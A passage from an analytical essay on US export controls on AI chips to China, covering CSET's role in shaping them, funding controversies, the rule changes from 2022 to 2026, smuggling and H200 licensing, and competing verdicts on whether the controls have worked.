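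CSET's influence on the AI chip controls is harder to judge. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that the United States would not sell AI chips to China "at all". Earlier measures had mostly targeted particular companies, and the economic departments were reluctant to go much further. Some restriction would probably have followed anyway, because ChatGPT would have made chip controls much easier to argue for a few months later. By then, Chinese companies might have bought large numbers of H100s. The most plausible effect of the former CSET staff was to make the chip controls come earlier and cover more buyers.

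That is still not quite the same as an effect of CSET, since Matheny and Buchanan might have reached the White House without it. Matheny had run an intelligence research agency before he founded CSET, and Buchanan was a Georgetown professor. Khan, however, had worked as a lawyer at technology companies, including Hewlett-Packard, according to ARLIS. His CSET papers are the most obvious reason for the NSC to have hired him to work on chips.

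Khan later advised the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, created in January 2023, and then worked for the Commerce Secretary. The Department of Commerce's *Saif Khan; Senior Advisor to the Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies* gives his title there, and the Institute for Progress, the think tank where he is now a fellow, says he was the Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy. Neither source gives dates for the post, so it is unclear which of the later BIS rules he worked on. The first of those rules came out in October 2023.

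The strategy paper of summer 2021 would be better evidence of CSET's influence than any of these careers. The case would be much stronger if the paper drew on Khan's table of cut-offs or his analysis of the SMIC restriction. If it relied mainly on work by NSCAI, the Pentagon or BIS, CSET would look more like one of several groups that had reached similar conclusions.

### The argument over money

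If CSET's former staff did bring the chip controls forward, it matters that CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023), summarising the report, called this covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Washington's attention away from AI's more immediate risks and towards its long-term ones.

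The Washington Examiner took up the complaint in 2026 with documents about Buchanan's appointment. Matheny had hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and other organisations. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls.

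Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had complained in 2024 that such appointments let AI companies influence policy "from the inside". Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed the law and the ethics rules, and that he took direction only from Biden and senior White House officials. He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The newspaper also asked for comment from Matheny, who now runs the research organisation RAND, but printed no reply.

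The salary arrangement is lawful and common, and because the government reimbursed Georgetown, Open Philanthropy was not paying for Buchanan's work in the White House. Khan and Flynn had published their main proposals by April 2020, before Anthropic existed, which is evidence against the idea that CSET designed the controls to benefit the company. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that these ties do not prove that anyone took instructions.

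Donors can still have influence without giving instructions. Open Philanthropy chose to spend heavily on research into AI and security when few others did, which gave people such as Khan time to become experts on chips. When a new administration wanted such experts, many of those available had worked at CSET. Whether that influence was undue depends partly on whether other views, including those of the chip companies, had a fair hearing. The chip companies lobbied hard, and the Treasury argued for continued trade at cabinet level.

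Much of the wider criticism concerns later events. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to start and two former CSET employees help to run. One Horizon fellow studied export controls at BIS and another supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but the article does not connect either with the October 2022 rule. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. The article also reports that Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls". He was speaking a year after the first rule, in the month BIS tightened it.

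Carnegie reports that NSC staff used informal channels to leading AI companies when they assessed the risks and settled on fairly aggressive restrictions in the original decision. Carnegie does not name the companies or describe their advice, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was among them or whether any of them asked for the controls.

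## Whether the controls have worked

Nvidia quickly got around the October 2022 rule by selling China versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections, the A800 and H800. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China in late 2023 that the slower connections did not appear to hinder Chinese AI developers much. The rule's first year is therefore poor evidence of what happens when China loses access to the best chips. BIS has also changed the controls many times since then, so their record reflects several different policies.

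### How the rules changed

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on connection speed and made computing power alone enough to restrict a chip. It added a limit on computing power per square millimetre of silicon, so that companies could not escape the rule by linking many small chips. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' facilities abroad. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Department had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies refused.

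The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to restrict their own chipmaking equipment. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls this a political success but notes that neither country matched every American control. Neither barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese fabs, for example. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. In its last days the Biden administration added a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025.

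President Trump tightened some controls, then relaxed them in exchange for revenue or Chinese concessions. In April 2025 his administration banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. That summer it reversed the ban in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue from the chip's sales to China. It restricted chip design software in May and lifted the restriction in July, after China resumed some exports of rare earths. In November it suspended for a year the Affiliates Rule, which had extended the restrictions on listed companies to the firms they own. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion*. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay the government 25 per cent of the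 proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The remote-access rule of November 2026, by contrast, tightened the controls. It restricts the data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fears that buyers there will pass them on, as Morrison Foerster reports. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the NSC and the Treasury, which was once the main opponent of the controls, with writing the rule.

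### What Nvidia may sell to China now

As of early December 2026, Nvidia may sell the H200 and weaker chips to buyers in China if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a licence. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) sets the terms. BIS decides case by case on chips that score below 21,000 for computing speed and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The original speed limit was 4,800. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and Nvidia may send China no more than half as many of each product as it ships to customers in the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny licences for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, and for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

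In practice, Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). But in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

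China's government was the main obstacle to H200 imports. It let in the first deliveries in August but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped without explanation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

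### The competing verdicts

Khan and McGuire, who both worked on the controls, believe the controls hold China back and should be tighter. In 2025 Trump suggested he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version of its B300, a Blackwell chip. Khan told The Wire China that Chinese companies would buy more of them to make up the difference, and that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in the council's 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that a fixed limit on chips hurts more every year, because each generation of AI models needs far more computing power than the last. He never expected the controls to stop China from building a good model in 2025.

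Critics reply that the controls delay China at most, and push it to build its own industry. Yellen's Treasury had made this argument before the rule came out. Raimondo, who enforced the controls and pressed allies to join them, said in December 2024 that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". An Nvidia spokesperson said the controls had "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return". *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report (Wessner 2026), concludes that controls can slow China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and recommends combining narrower restrictions with investment at home. Two CSET researchers, Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise, made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* with the political scientist Charles Kupchan, so CSET's own experts disagree about the policy its former staff helped create.

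A third group thinks the idea was sound but poorly executed. Allen told The Wire China that it makes sense to sell China either almost everything or almost nothing. He said that alarming China into replacing American technology while still selling it the tools to do so was "the worst of all possible worlds". *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accuses Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". By September 2025 BIS had lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. Kessler later pressed the remaining staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

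McGuire also admits that the controls have loopholes, so he and the third group disagree mainly about how much damage the loopholes have done. The disagreement with Nvidia and Raimondo is more fundamental, because if they are right, better enforcement would only make China self-sufficient sooner.

### How many AI chips China can make

In 2026 China will make only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as American companies, according to IAPS, which supports the controls. The Chinese chips are also of lower quality. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that China could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. There are three times as many H200s waiting in Hong Kong. But David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, criticised the Biden administration for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export.

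Even if IAPS's estimate is off by several times, China is still far from replacing Nvidia. This is good evidence that the equipment controls have worked so far, since China has plenty of money and demand for chips.

The gap in computing power that companies can actually use is much smaller, partly because Chinese companies also use imported, smuggled and rented American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by a research firm, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, and projects the American lead under two policies:

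| US policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China, with Chinese firms renting computing power from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement and no more H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement produces a larger American lead. But critics say strict controls make Chinese production grow faster. If strict enforcement turned slow growth into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as Rhodium projects for the looser policy with slow growth. The critics would then be right that strict enforcement gained nothing by 2030, though the United States would still have had a much larger lead in 2027. How much that earlier lead matters depends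 on how fast AI develops. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls think it matters a great deal, because AI may soon be able to build its own successors.

### Whether a shortage of chips limits Chinese models

In early 2025, more than two years after the controls began, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that impressed many Americans. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the Council on Foreign Relations podcast and had supported the controls in 2022, told McGuire that the release made him doubt them. Mallaby estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind American ones, and thinks such a short lag may matter less than how quickly each country adopts AI in its economy and armed forces. McGuire replied that a lead of 18 to 24 months would be too large for China to overcome through faster adoption, and that the lead should grow as training becomes more expensive.

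McGuire's best evidence is that leaders at DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies say a lack of computing power holds them back. American companies complain of shortages too. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that TSMC and the memory makers could not keep up with demand anywhere. A shortage in China therefore does not prove that the controls work, but Chinese companies have far fewer chips to begin with.

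The short lag is also weaker evidence against the controls than it seems, because Chinese companies did not have to train their models in China. Until November 2026 they could legally rent the best American chips in other countries. McGuire said that DeepSeek could legally have trained its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's computers. If Chinese companies have relied heavily on rented American chips, the remote-access rule should slow their releases over the next year.

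Smuggling has also supplied some chips, but its scale is uncertain. The Singapore company Megaspeed bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro 2026). That is twice what Nvidia earned from its licensed sales to China in the quarter before it stopped shipping. American authorities suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get around the controls, which Megaspeed denies. The purchases are an upper limit on how much of this hardware could have reached China, since Megaspeed also rented out computing power from abroad. BIS put the company on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, months after other officials had urged it to, according to Rhodium Group.

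Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he conceded to Congress in December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At a Senate hearing the next day, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat both treated the leaks as a threat to national security, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

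### Whether China would have built its own industry anyway

China was trying to replace American chip technology before the October 2022 rule. Allen told The Wire China that Chinese spending on this effort had reached tens of billions of dollars in 2018 and 2019. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC had 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain.

This shows that the rule did not start the effort, but export controls may still have contributed to it. By 2019 the United States had already acted against Fujian Jinhua and Huawei, which gave other Chinese companies reason to prepare to be next. The 2022 rule then gave every advanced Chinese fab the same reason. In another CSIS report, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that the equipment controls "turbocharged" the search for substitutes. They found Chinese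 fabs replacing American machines with machines from China and third countries. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which sell chipmaking equipment, paid for the report, although the same worry appears in CSET's early papers.

China's recent behaviour counts against the critics' argument that selling it AI chips keeps it dependent on the United States. In November 2025 the Chinese government reportedly told state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips. When the United States offered the H200, China restricted imports, and in January 2026 it discouraged purchases of the chip. The Chinese government evidently wants its own industry whether or not American chips are for sale.

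Chinese AI companies still want Nvidia's chips, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026. Khan's original plan relied on that commercial demand to keep money away from Chinese chipmakers. It might have worked better in 2020, before the controls gave Beijing such a strong reason to overrule its own companies. By 2026, refusing to sell chips probably did little to change what the Chinese government wanted, though it still led companies that would have preferred Nvidia to buy from Huawei.

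### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia's revenue in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, despite the controls. China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent because sales elsewhere grew faster. Nvidia would have sold more without the controls, but it had little trouble finding other buyers. When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia used the manufacturing capacity at TSMC to make newer chips for American customers, according to CNAS. While chips are scarce, a lost sale to China costs Nvidia little and lets an American company buy chips it could not otherwise get. That could change if supply catches up with demand.

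Equipment makers have more to lose, since a fab that has switched to a Chinese or Japanese machine may not switch back. Their recent sales understate the damage. Allen says Chinese companies stockpiled machines before they had a business case for them, which equipment makers called "non-market demand". Some of those sales would otherwise have come in later years, so if the stockpiling stops, the companies' revenue will fall, partly because of the controls and partly because they sold the machines early.

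### Khan's forecasts from 2021

In his January 2021 brief, Khan predicted that China would build no more fab capacity at 16 nm and below if controls covered those nodes. That now looks wrong. SMIC was making 7 nm chips by July 2022, although this alone does not refute Khan, because SMIC already owned the machines. Biden officials expected the loss of spare parts and maintenance to force SMIC to close its advanced lines or cut production drastically, but in 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC. Huawei has also used networks of affiliated companies to obtain older ASML immersion lithography machines, according to IAPS. These can make advanced chips, although less efficiently than EUV machines.

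But Khan's forecast assumed that the producing countries would act together, and they did not. The United States acted alone at first and left lithography off its new list of machines. China had time to stockpile before the Netherlands and Japan joined, and South Korea remained an important source of spare parts. Allen thought that only the October 2023 revision, which restricted Dutch immersion machines, would make it hard for SMIC to expand its 7 nm production several times over. SMIC's progress therefore contradicts Khan's forecast but supports his warning that controls without allies would fail. It also shows a practical weakness in his plan, because China can buy machines while the United States negotiates with its allies.

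Khan also predicted that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV lithography. Here the conditions were close to those he assumed, since the Netherlands has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Either date would be earlier than Khan's, but his prediction was about commercial production, not the first working chips. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to turn EUV into a product, and IAPS still considered the technology a major bottleneck for China in 2026.
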